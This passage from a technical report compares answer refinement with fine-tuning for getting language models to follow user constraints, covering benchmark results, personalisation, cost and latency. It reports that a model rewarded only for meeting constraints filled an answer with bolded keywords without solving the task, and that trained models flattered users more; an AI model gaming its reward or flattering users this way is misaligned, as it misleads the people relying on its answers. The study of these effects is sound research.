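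A larger study shows how easily general quality can pass for personal fit. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

- the standard model
- a model with information about the person in its prompt
- a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings
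- a model trained to adapt to each person's own ratings

People preferred the two specially trained models to the other two, but adapting to the individual added little beyond the gains from training on everyone's ratings. Both specially trained models also flattered users more and wrote longer answers. Beating a generic answer is therefore weak evidence of personalisation. It is fairer to compare a personalised answer with one improved for everybody, as in PREFINE's test against Self-Refine.

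### Thin, irrelevant and outdated profiles

Users' descriptions of their own taste may not fill the gaps in a profile. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Broad priorities, such as creativity or factual accuracy, were weak guides to which measurable features people rewarded. Requests for shorter or longer answers were more informative, even when they came from earlier conversations. A profile entry such as "Keep refund emails under 80 words" is therefore more useful than "values concision".

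Most of these people had only about six recorded conversations, too few to estimate their individual tastes well. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. With so little history, a system may do better to improve answers for everyone and adapt to personal style only when a user explicitly asks.

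More user history helps only if it is relevant. RPO improved when the rewriter trained with four past items instead of two, but six were no better and sometimes slightly worse. When Hao and colleagues replaced the most relevant items with random ones from the same user's history, the average error on product ratings rose from 0.231 to 0.351. PerFine has the same weakness, because an irrelevant review can mislead both the writer and the judge.

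Some preferences don't apply to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys a lively home full of guests and asks for a gift to cheer up a moody cat. If a judge checked every answer against the whole profile, the answer might be rewritten to suggest a party. The "applies to" column in the structured list can prevent this for preferences as well as rules.

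Users' tastes also change, but none of the three methods was tested for this. RPO kept its lead when the test used each user's later items, but that doesn't show what happens after a deliberate change of style. The judge may keep flagging the new style as a fault, and the rewriter may keep changing it back. This risk is greatest when the system relies on past writing, since a worker who has decided to sound less formal still has hundreds of formal emails on file. Dating each entry and giving recent corrections priority over old samples would help.

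## Fine-tuning the model for the same constraints

Even if refinement corrects every fault in one refund email, the next draft may have the same faults. The company could instead fine-tune the model until most of its first drafts needed no correction.

### From requests to a trained model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect requests with constraints, either from real use or by adding constraints to ordinary requests.
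2. Have one or more models answer each request, preferably several times.
3. Run the checkers and keep the answers that meet every constraint.
4. Train the model on those answers. Preference training also needs some of the failures, as the worse half of each pair.
5. Test the model on new requests, including types of constraint that did not appear in training.

Reinforcement learning skips the second and third steps, because it needs no ready-made answers.

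The last step matters because a model can get better at the constraints it was trained on without getting much better at others. When Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval's 25 familiar types of constraint, while much larger models scored below 50% on IFBench's new types.

Filtering also removes hard requests more often than easy ones. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer requests with up to five constraints. The best model met every constraint in 26% of cases and the worst in 6%. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to requests with one constraint and only 2% to requests with five. The models also tended to fail on the same requests, so using more models added few correct answers to the hard ones.

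### How RECAST builds its examples

One way around this shortage is to start from a good answer and work out which constraints it meets. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, did this with about 30,000 requests and answers from a public dataset:

1. Programs look for properties that an answer already has, such as its length, its first word or valid JSON, and turn each one into a constraint.
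2. A language model proposes constraints on style, tone and content that seem to fit the answer. A judge then discards those that the answer doesn't meet.
3. A model picks constraints that the request lacks and that go together. Four models each work them into the request, then vote on the best version.
4. The same four models answer the new request and vote on the best answer.

This method might take a good refund email and extract the constraints "at most 80 words", "begin with 'Hi there'" and "apologise for the delay". These can't contradict each other, because one real answer met all three.

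The finished dataset has 29,939 examples with an average of 13.4 constraints each. Programs can check an average of 4.8 of these, and the rest need a judge.

Adding constraints to the training requests can evidently lower compliance if the answers don't match the new requests. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30.5 across several compliance scores after training on the full dataset and 27.0 after training on the original one. When Guo and colleagues added the constraints but kept the old answers, it averaged only 18.3. They attribute this to mismatches between the new requests and the old answers. Such mismatches are a little surprising because the constraints came from those answers, but a model may have changed some constraints while writing them into the requests.

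### What RECAST's training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and then added a reinforcement learning stage. The reward was the share of constraints that an answer met. Programs checked some constraints, and a judge checked the rest. The table shows how often an answer met every constraint in a request.

| Model | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 15 constraints | All available |
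|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta trained it | 15.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST SFT | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST SFT and reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.5% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 13.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone worked about as well as Meta's much larger training programme. Reinforcement learning helped most with the longer lists of constraints and brought the small model close to GPT-4o.

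The improvement was mainly in constraints that need a judge. Averaged over the four list lengths, Meta's version met all the judged constraints in 62.5% of requests, and the RECAST SFT model did so in 70.0%. For constraints checked by a program, the figures were 11.4% and 12.5%. GPT-4o judged the test answers and was also one of the four models that had written and chosen the training answers, so the larger gain on judged constraints may partly reflect GPT-4o's bias.

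Some of the skill carried over between kinds of constraint. Models trained on only one kind, either program-checked or judged, did better on the other kind than a model trained on the original dataset.

### Reinforcement learning and unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tested more strictly whether training carries over to new constraint types, since none of the 58 types in IFBench appeared in training. They added constraints to public requests, using IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, and used a list of conflicting types to prevent impossible combinations. They then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through SFT and DPO.

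| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, familiar types | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, unfamiliar types | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench constraints on format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench constraints on counts | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The model got better at constraints it had never seen, though it still failed more than half of the IFBench requests. The gain was smallest for count constraints.

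Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though the test requests had no more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one whose training included the lower range, but training on a wider range than the test's did no harm and often helped. A company that usually wants 80-word emails should therefore train on a wide range of limits.

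Some types of constraint need their own training examples. When Pyatkin and colleagues left all the length constraints or all the keyword constraints out of training, IFEval scores dropped the most. Leaving out the constraints on capital letters or format hardly changed the scores.

They also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same requests and checking programs.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
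|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | Reinforcement learning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning was clearly better than DPO on familiar constraints. Its lead on unfamiliar ones was small, and the 1.3 points in the last two rows amount to four of IFBench's 300 requests. DPO may have done worse because its training pairs need a correct answer, and the models produced few correct answers to hard requests. Reinforcement learning can use a hard request if one of the model's attempts scores better than the others.

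### Training a model to rewrite

A developer can also train a model to rewrite answers. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues gave the model a request without its constraint, an answer to that request, and a message asking for a rewrite that met the constraint. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's IFBench scores after three kinds of training.

| Training requests | Answering directly | Rewriting an earlier answer |
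|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Rewrites only | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Whatever the training, the model met unfamiliar constraints far more often when it rewrote an answer than when it wrote one from scratch. On IFEval's familiar constraint types, the difference was smaller and depended on the training. After training only on direct answers, the model scored 89.1 when answering directly and 85.2 when rewriting. Rewriting scored higher after training only on rewrites (90.2 to 81.5) and after training on both (89.5 to 86.6). This suggests that rewriting adds little for constraints the developer has trained the model to meet directly, but still helps with new ones.

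The comparison isn't quite even, because the rewriting message presents the constraint alone, while a direct request mixes it with the task. Presenting the constraint separately may account for some of the difference, and a system that rewrites can do that too.

### When the constraint crowds out the task

Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints does not train it to answer the question. After reinforcement learning, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares answers to general requests. Its scores for school mathematics and general knowledge dropped by only one or two points.

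Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. A model was asked which price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and was told to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight several passages. It filled its answer with the keywords, repeated in bold, and never solved the problem.

To fix this, they added a second reward for the quality of the answer. If the checking program gave an answer a score *V* above zero, a separate model rated its quality. A rating above 7, which was about average, changed the reward to *V* + 1, and a lower rating changed it to *V* − 0.5, as it would have for the keyword-filled answer.

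| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and quality rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The second reward restored most of the lost quality but removed about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. A different balance of the two rewards might do better. With only these results, a developer has to decide whether quality or the IFBench gain matters more.

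### Training a model to drop old rules

IFEval and IFBench never withdraw a constraint. StateWise, the method that Varshney and Yadav developed, trains a model for conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws rules. It has three stages:

1. The model learns to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn constraints, and to answer when given the correct list. The example answers come from the untrained model, and programs keep only those that pass.
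2. The model writes its own lists and answers for new conversations. A turn becomes training data only if the list is exactly right and the answer meets every active constraint without obeying a withdrawn one.
3. The model goes through preference training on pairs of its own answers. The better answer passes every check. In about 70% of pairs, the worse answer obeys a withdrawn rule, and in the rest it breaks an active one.

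Suppose the support worker has just allowed commas again. The better answer would use them normally, and the worse one would still avoid them.

The main test used 300 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, covering 18 types of constraint, six of which were new to the model. A conversation succeeded only if every answer met all the active constraints and showed no relapse.

| Version | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
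|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Untrained, with a perfect list of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |
| After the two supervised stages | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After the preference stage | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |

The supervised stages made the model more likely to follow rules, including those the user had withdrawn. Ordinary training on single requests had a similar but milder effect, raising relapse from 13.0% to 16.4%. Varshney and Yadav attribute this to filtering, which removes bad answers from the training data without showing the model that they are bad.

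Poor memory doesn't explain the result. In a second test with only familiar types of constraint, the supervised model wrote a perfect list, including withdrawn rules, in 92% of turns, but still relapsed 25.8% of the time. On the main test, its lists were perfect in only 51% of turns, so it also had trouble tracking unfamiliar constraints.

The preference stage was short, at 931 pairs and 59 training steps. To find out why it worked, Varshney and Yadav changed the pairs.

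| Pairs used in the preference stage | Relapse |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Half of the labels swapped | 24.2% |
| Only broken active constraints | 28.4% |
| Only obeyed withdrawn rules | 14.2% |
| Both kinds of mistake | 9.4% |

Training on broken active constraints alone made relapse worse, so the pairs have to contain the particular mistake that the developer wants to remove.

Relapse also fell between the supervised stages and the preference stage in other tests, from 26.3% to 9.7% when the researchers repeated the training, from 26.8% to 13.4% with unfamiliar wordings, and from 22.0% to 14.4% with Qwen2.5 7B. The improvement over the untrained model is less certain. In the repeated Llama run, relapse was 12.4% before any training and 9.7% at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

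### Training compared with a perfect list

StateWise offers the closest direct comparison between fine-tuning a model and giving it a structured list of the user's constraints. The trained model and the untrained model with a perfect list succeeded in about the same number of conversations, and the two-point difference is well within chance. The trained model relapsed less, but the model with the list met more of the active constraints.

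Whether fine-tuning or the list scored higher depended on the model and the wording. Fine-tuning scored 35.7% with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 26.0% for the list, but the list scored higher on unfamiliar wordings, 40.3% to 34.0%.

Also naming the withdrawn rules in the list raised the untrained model's relapse rate to 38.0%. The trained model wrote such lists for itself and was not misled by them.

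In this experiment, Varshney and Yadav compared training against structured context but did not test rewriting. The system supplied the list before the model answered, and did not check the draft or send it back. Programs could have caught many of the remaining faults, and in the ReBIND experiments on code, reporting violations removed most relapses. A version with checks and rewrites might therefore have beaten both the list and the training.

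Two other details affect the comparison. The list was always correct, which a real system could not guarantee, and the trained model also used extra tokens because it wrote out its own list before every answer.

### What the training cost elsewhere

StateWise lowered Llama's IFEval score from 72.5% to 66.0%. Most of that loss came from the supervised stages, which left the score at 66.7%. On Multi-IF, a test in which constraints accumulate and the user never withdraws any, the score at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%.

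The researchers tried to limit the damage by mixing the old weights with the new ones:

*θ* = *θ*(original) + *α* × (*θ*(trained) − *θ*(original)).

Setting *α* to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Mixing requires no further training.

| *α* | Relapse | Successful conversations | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 41.3% | 70.6% |
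| 0.75 | 12.5% | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% |

The half-and-half model had the most successful conversations and lost little on IFEval, but its relapse rate was no better than the untrained model's. Varshney and Yadav suggest that adding ordinary requests to the training data might avoid the trade-off, but they did not try it.

RECAST had smaller side effects. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Llama averaged 32.1 on two tests of science and reasoning, compared with 33.7 after training on the original dataset. Qwen averaged 35.0, compared with 37.6. Reinforcement learning then raised both averages slightly above the scores from training on the original dataset.

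### Turning refined answers into training data

A system that refines answers also produces material for training. Each successful repair leaves a request, a faulty draft and a corrected version, which a developer can use in different ways:

| Training method | What the refund case contributes |
|---|---|
| SFT | The request and the corrected email, without the draft, so that the model learns to write the corrected version first |
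| Preference training | The corrected email as the better answer and the 90-word draft as the worse one |
| Reinforcement learning | A corrected version of each new answer that the model writes during training |

The last option is the newest. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) used it to solve a common problem with reinforcement learning, which can push a model so far from its starting point that it begins to write nonsense. Developers usually prevent this by penalising any drift from the original model, but the penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

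In their method, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the rewriter:

1. The model in training answers a request.
2. The rewriter receives the request and the answer. It repeats the answer word for word if it is good, and otherwise makes the smallest correction it can.
3. The system scores both versions and discards the correction unless it scores higher.
4. The model trains on its reward as usual and also learns to imitate the corrections that survived.

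Ma and colleagues tried this on dialogue and programming, not on user constraints. With a 3-billion-parameter model, training eventually collapsed without any restraint, levelled off with the usual penalty, and kept raising scores with the rewriter.

They also trained a small coding model and tested it on four sets of programming problems. It solved an average of 25.2% before training, 29.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.0% after training with the rewriter, which took 48% longer.

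The rewriter became less useful as the model improved. By late in the training, it improved fewer than 10% of the answers, and more of its changes made them worse. Without the third step, these bad corrections limited the model's progress. Refinement at the time of use has the same weakness when the model is strong, because its drafts contain few errors to fix and a lot that a rewrite could make worse.

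For user constraints, the scores could come from programs that count words and find commas. Scoring a friendly tone would again require a judge, and any bias in the judge would end up in the model's weights.

### Training on DVR's repairs

Zhang and colleagues trained for user constraints by running DPO on drafts and rewrites from DVR, their method of repairing one fault at a time. They used a pair only if the share of constraints met was more than 40 percentage points higher in the rewrite than in the draft. For a request with six constraints, the rewrite had to meet at least three more than the draft.

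The model learned from its own corrected answers, without imitating a stronger model. When requests had six constraints, Llama 3.1 8B met all of them in 17.0% of cases, up from 6.3%.

DVR itself scored far higher than the trained models on such requests, at 49.2%, but the prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models without any examples in the prompt, while DVR's drafts came from prompts with five worked examples. The table separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the method.

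| Model and number of constraints | Untrained, no examples | Trained, no examples | Untrained, five examples | DVR, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 | 62.5% | 83.7% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 | 23.2% | 55.6% | 62.5% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 6 | 6.3% | 17.0% | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 1 | 60.1% | 85.0% | 77.0% | 94.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 3 | 23.8% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 64.1% |
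| Mistral 7B, 6 | 3.7% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 23.6% |

Putting five examples in the prompt helped Llama more than the training did, but the training helped Mistral more. A fair comparison would either give the trained model the same five examples or remove them from DVR.

The results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to do part of what refinement does. A company could start with refinement, save the successful rewrites, and fine-tune the model on them once it had enough.

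### Rewriting and SFT on the same test

Guo and colleagues ran DVR and SFT on the same test requests. They counted only program-checked constraints, because DVR's tools can't handle the others. The table shows the share of requests for which an answer met all of these constraints, averaged over the four list lengths.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instruction-trained model | 11.4% | 10.6% |
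| The same model with DVR | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Base model after RECAST SFT | 12.5% | 13.0% |

SFT did nearly twice as well as DVR on this test. But DVR had nearly doubled Llama's score on Zhang and colleagues' own six-constraint requests, and here it did worse than no refinement at all, so something about this test evidently made it less effective.

One possible cause is that the tools cover IFEval's types of constraint, while RECAST has others, such as "around 200 words". A tool for strict limits could apply these wrongly, and the rewriter would then change a text that already met the constraint. Another possible cause is the number of constraints. Small models often chose the wrong set of tools for six constraints, and most of these requests had at least ten.

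The test also favoured SFT, because Guo and colleagues built it from examples in the RECAST dataset. The two methods started from different weights too, as DVR used the instruction-trained models and SFT used the base models. The result is a reason not to use a refinement method on constraints its checkers weren't made for, but it is only weak evidence that training beats refinement when the checkers work.

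### When training improves only the form

SFT can teach a model what a good answer looks like without teaching it how to produce one. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, found a clear case in the management of power grids. The task is to decide how much each power station should generate, at the lowest cost. The constraints are physical ones, unlike those a user sets on an email:

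- Each generator has to stay within its limits.
- The voltage at each point in the grid has to stay within its limits.
- The power flowing into and out of each point has to balance.

The models had to give their solutions in JSON. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions, more of their answers were valid JSON and their numbers were closer to the right ones. But they still met only about 55% to 60% of the constraints.

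Even that figure overstates the results. On a grid with 30 points, Qwen3 8B met all the generator and voltage limits both before and after training, but it balanced the power at only 0.2% of the points before and 4.2% after. Balancing the power was the hard part and made up about 40% of the checks, so a model could fail almost all of it and still score nearly 60% with a solution that nobody could use to run a grid.

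Reinforcement learning with a reward for each constraint met had mixed results. The share of points that a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B balanced rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-point grid, but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on a smaller grid.

Bernier and colleagues gave the models no calculator or other tools, and finding the balance takes long calculations that engineers leave to specialised software. No number of examples is likely to make a language model reliable at this. Rewriting may not help much either, because the model may be unable to correct an imbalance even when a program reports it. It is better to have the model set up the problem and let the software solve it.

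For ordinary user constraints, researchers should report results by constraint type. An average can rise because a model has learned to follow formats, even if the model does no better on the constraint the user cares about most.

### How to test the two methods fairly

None of these experiments gives refinement and fine-tuning an equal chance on the same model. A fair test would compare five versions of it, all with the same prompt and the same list of constraints:

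| Version | Weights | What happens at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | The model writes one answer |
| Repeated sampling | Original | The model writes several answers and a checker picks one |
| Refinement | Original | A checker reports faults and the model rewrites its draft |
| Fine-tuning | Trained | The model writes several answers and a checker picks one |
| Both | Trained | A checker reports faults and the model rewrites its draft |

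The baseline shows how well the list works alone, and repeated sampling shows how much of refinement's gain comes from extra attempts. The last version matters because the methods may work best together, as Pyatkin and colleagues' rewriting scores suggest.

The test requests should come from real use, and the researchers should keep them out of the training data and any store of past repairs. Half of the requests could use types of constraint that appeared in training and half could use new types, with separate results for each, since fine-tuning is likely to look best on the types it trained on.

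Every version except the baseline should be allowed the same number of tokens per request, including any that a judge uses. If refinement takes an average of 600 tokens for a draft, a check and a rewrite, and the trained model writes an answer in 200, the trained model should get three attempts, or fewer if a judge has to choose between them. The researchers can report the cost of training separately, because the cost per request depends on how many requests the company expects.

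The checker that scores the final answers must not have been used in the training or the rewriting. For word counts and commas, somebody else can write a second checking program from the user's original wording. For tone, people should rate the answers without knowing which version produced them.

The test also has to check whether the methods make answers worse. All five versions should answer some requests that have no constraints and complete an unrelated benchmark, such as one in mathematics. Refinement doesn't change the model's weights, so it should do no harm there unless its checker flags answers that have nothing wrong with them. On the constrained requests, people should compare the content of the answers side by side, because any of the methods can meet a word limit by leaving out something the customer needs.

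Small tests can easily mislead researchers comparing refinement with fine-tuning. If the two methods produce different verdicts on a fifth of the requests, researchers need about 1,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four percentage points. They should also train the model at least twice, since StateWise clearly reduced relapse below the untrained model's rate in one Llama run but may not have in the other.

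## Cost, latency and control

Rewriting answers adds a small cost to every request. Fine-tuning costs much more at the start, and again each time the company retrains the model, but it can make each request cheaper. The cheaper option overall depends mainly on how many requests the company handles before its rules or its model change.

### The extra cost of a request

Every draft needs a check, but only the drafts that the checker flags need a rewrite and a second check:

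extra cost per request = check + share of drafts flagged × (rewrite + recheck)

Providers charge by the token, and the tokens a model writes cost more than the tokens it reads. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model. It charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, a small model that could serve as the judge.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a ratio of about 0.75 English words per token, so the 90-word refund draft is about 120 tokens. The other token counts in this table are rough assumptions.

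| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by GPT-6.2 Sol | 600 | 120 | $0.0024 |
| Tone check by GPT-6 Luna | 300 | 60 | $0.00006 |
| Rewrite by GPT-6.2 Sol | 800 | 100 | $0.0026 |

Programs check the word limit, commas and date at almost no cost. If the checkers flag 25% of drafts, about the share that DeCRIM rewrote, the extra cost is $0.00006 + 0.25 × ($0.0026 + $0.00006), or about $0.0007, which is 30% of the price of the draft.

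Each further round adds the same amount for every email that still fails. At the repair rates from the pilot run described earlier, a limit of three rounds leads to an average of 1.85 rewrites per flagged draft and raises the extra cost to about $0.0013.

The price of the check matters most, because the company pays it on every request. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol judged each of the four constraints in a separate call, reading 300 tokens and writing 100 each time. One check would then cost $0.0064, more than twice the cost of the draft, and the total extra cost would be about $0.0087.

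In Ferraz and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo cost $4.10 to judge 982 constraints when it judged all of a request's constraints together, $6.50 when it judged them one at a time, and $8.30 when it also reasoned about each one. Each group of crowd workers cost $300 for the same job.

Reasoning can also make rewrites much more expensive, since providers charge for it as output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, rewriting the refund email with 240 tokens of reasoning would cost two cents, the figure used in the pilot run.

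### Overheads in practice

Mistral 7B took 2.5 hours to write single answers to the 302 RealInstruct requests, and between 5.6 and 11.2 hours with the different versions of DeCRIM. DeCRIM rewrote 25% of the drafts. Rewriting each of those once would have added only about 0.6 hours, so repeated rounds and DeCRIM's extra steps probably account for most of the increase. Ferraz and colleagues found that most revisions happened in the first round, so later rounds added less and less time.

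Long texts cost more to refine. In PREFINE, the method for personalised stories, each loop of criticism and rewriting added about 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, each loop costs 1.6 cents, so seven cost about 11 cents. Ueda and Takayanagi ran every loop to study how results changed with the number of loops. They suggest that a working system could stop once the simulated reader's scores were good enough, and could store the reader's description and rubric instead of processing them again each time.

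With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Sol costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2, although storing it for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million. The company can benefit by putting its fixed instructions first and the details of the refund last.

Caching lowers the cost of input tokens only, so generating the rewrite costs the same. In an example from Anthropic, a coding session reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Caching 40,000 of the input tokens lowers the bill from about $0.71 to $0.53, most of which pays for output.

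### When fine-tuning pays for itself

The number of requests needed to recover the cost of training is

break-even point = fixed cost of fine-tuning ÷ saving per request.

If fine-tuning costs $2,000 and saves $0.002 per request, it breaks even at one million requests. Retraining twice at the same price would raise that to three million.

Fine-tuning could save at most the $0.0007 that refinement adds to each refund email, so it would break even at about 2.8 million emails. For stories that would otherwise go through seven loops of PREFINE, it would break even at only about 18,000 stories. That is still more than one person would read, so training a separate model for each reader would never recover its cost. One model would have to serve many readers, as the trained rewriter in RPO does.

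Computing is often a small part of the fixed cost. Varshney and Yadav trained StateWise's Llama model in about two hours and 25 minutes on two A100 data-centre chips, which would cost about $10 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. This estimate excludes the time the model spent generating its own training examples, of which the two supervised stages used about 19,000.

Commercial training can be cheap too. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so three passes over 500 examples of 700 tokens each would cost about $26. Most of a $2,000 budget would therefore pay people to collect good examples, write checkers and test whether the model had become worse at anything else.

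Falling prices raise the break-even point. In summer 2026, the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens, and its output price fell by the same proportion, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A cut of that size would reduce a saving of $0.002 per request to $0.0004 and raise the break-even point from one million requests to five million.

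A newer general model can also cost less than an older fine-tuned one. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, so a refund email would cost about $0.0009. A draft from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.0001, so checks and rewrites could add about $0.0008 before the total reached the cost of the fine-tuned model's email.

### Which commercial models companies can still train

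OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its timetable, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only models with listed training prices, are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions.

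Google still offers supervised fine-tuning for Gemini, and Google Cloud's sample code trains Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's models are harder to fine-tune. As of July 2026, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's guide to fine-tuning on its cloud service for AI models, listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. It also listed several Llama models and Amazon's Nova models.

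Companies have far more choice among open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 14B and ten others that customers can train without managing servers. The service offers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Refinement needs none of these services. It works with any model that accepts a prompt, including the newest closed ones.

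### Why a checked answer appears later

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. A system that must check an answer before showing it has to wait for the full draft, because the last sentence may break the word limit or contradict the first. At 100 tokens per second, a 500-token draft delays the first visible word by five seconds, and any rewriting adds to the delay.

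The next table assumes that a check takes one second and ignores the short pause before a model starts writing.

| What happens to the 500-token answer | Wait for the first visible word |
|---|---|
| The system streams it unchecked | Almost none |
| It passes the check | 6 seconds |
| It fails, and the model rewrites all of it | 12 seconds |
| It fails, and the model rewrites one 25-token sentence | 7.25 seconds |

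If a quarter of the drafts need a full rewrite, the average wait is 7.5 seconds, but one user in four waits 12 seconds. A company should therefore measure its slowest answers as well as the average.

Real models may be slower than this. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article on Claude Opus 5, gives the model's speed as 52.8 tokens per second, so a 500-token draft would take about 9.5 seconds. A fast mode runs at roughly 2.5 times that speed and would cut the wait to just under 4 seconds.

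Anthropic and OpenAI charge more for faster responses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's fast mode at twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra costs three times the standard price, and six times from March 2027.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A smaller judge is usually faster and cheaper, but it may miss more faults or raise more false alarms. Programs avoid this trade-off because they can count words and find commas almost instantly.

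When several constraints need a judge, the system can check them in parallel, so four one-second checks take about one second instead of four. The company still pays for all four checks.

Rewriting only the part of an answer that breaks a constraint reduces cost and latency. If one sentence in a long answer contains a banned word, the rewriter can return a new version of just that sentence, and a program can insert it into the answer. The system should then recheck the whole answer.

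Some constraints allow partial streaming. If the user bans commas, a program can check each sentence as soon as the model finishes it, and the system can show the sentences that pass. This doesn't work for a word limit. If the limit is 80 words, the program can't detect a violation until the 81st word, and by then the user has seen the first 80, which the rewriter may need to change.

The system could also stream the draft with a label such as "checking", then replace it if necessary. That may suit the support worker, who reads each email before sending it. It would suit a customer less, because the draft might promise a refund that the corrected version doesn't.

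If nobody is waiting for the answer, latency hardly matters and the company can pay less. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that customers submit in batches for later processing. For some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI offers 30% off if it can take up to two hours to respond and 40% off if it can take up to eight.

A company can stream a fine-tuned model's answers immediately if it trusts them without a check. If it adds a checker, users must wait for the full draft, as they do with rewriting, although fewer answers should need a rewrite.

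### How much control each method gives

The two methods also differ in what a company has to do when something changes.

| Situation | Refinement | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A rule changes | Edit the list before the next answer | Prepare examples, retrain and test |
| A user withdraws a rule | Mark the entry as withdrawn | Retrain, or hope that a new instruction overrides the habit |
| One user has different rules | Keep a separate list | Train separate weights, or put the rules in the prompt |
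| Someone asks why an answer changed | Look up the drafts and check results | Nothing to look up unless a checker also ran |
| The provider replaces the model | Keep the list and test it again | Train the new model |
| The checker stops working | Send the draft unchecked or hold it | No effect if there is no checker |

A rule is slowest to change when the company has trained that particular rule into the model's weights. If every training example avoided commas, the model may keep avoiding them after the company allows them again.

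StateWise trains a model to follow whatever rules appear in its prompt, which avoids much of this problem because the company can change a rule without retraining. But the prompt has to contain the rules, so the company loses some of the savings from a shorter prompt.

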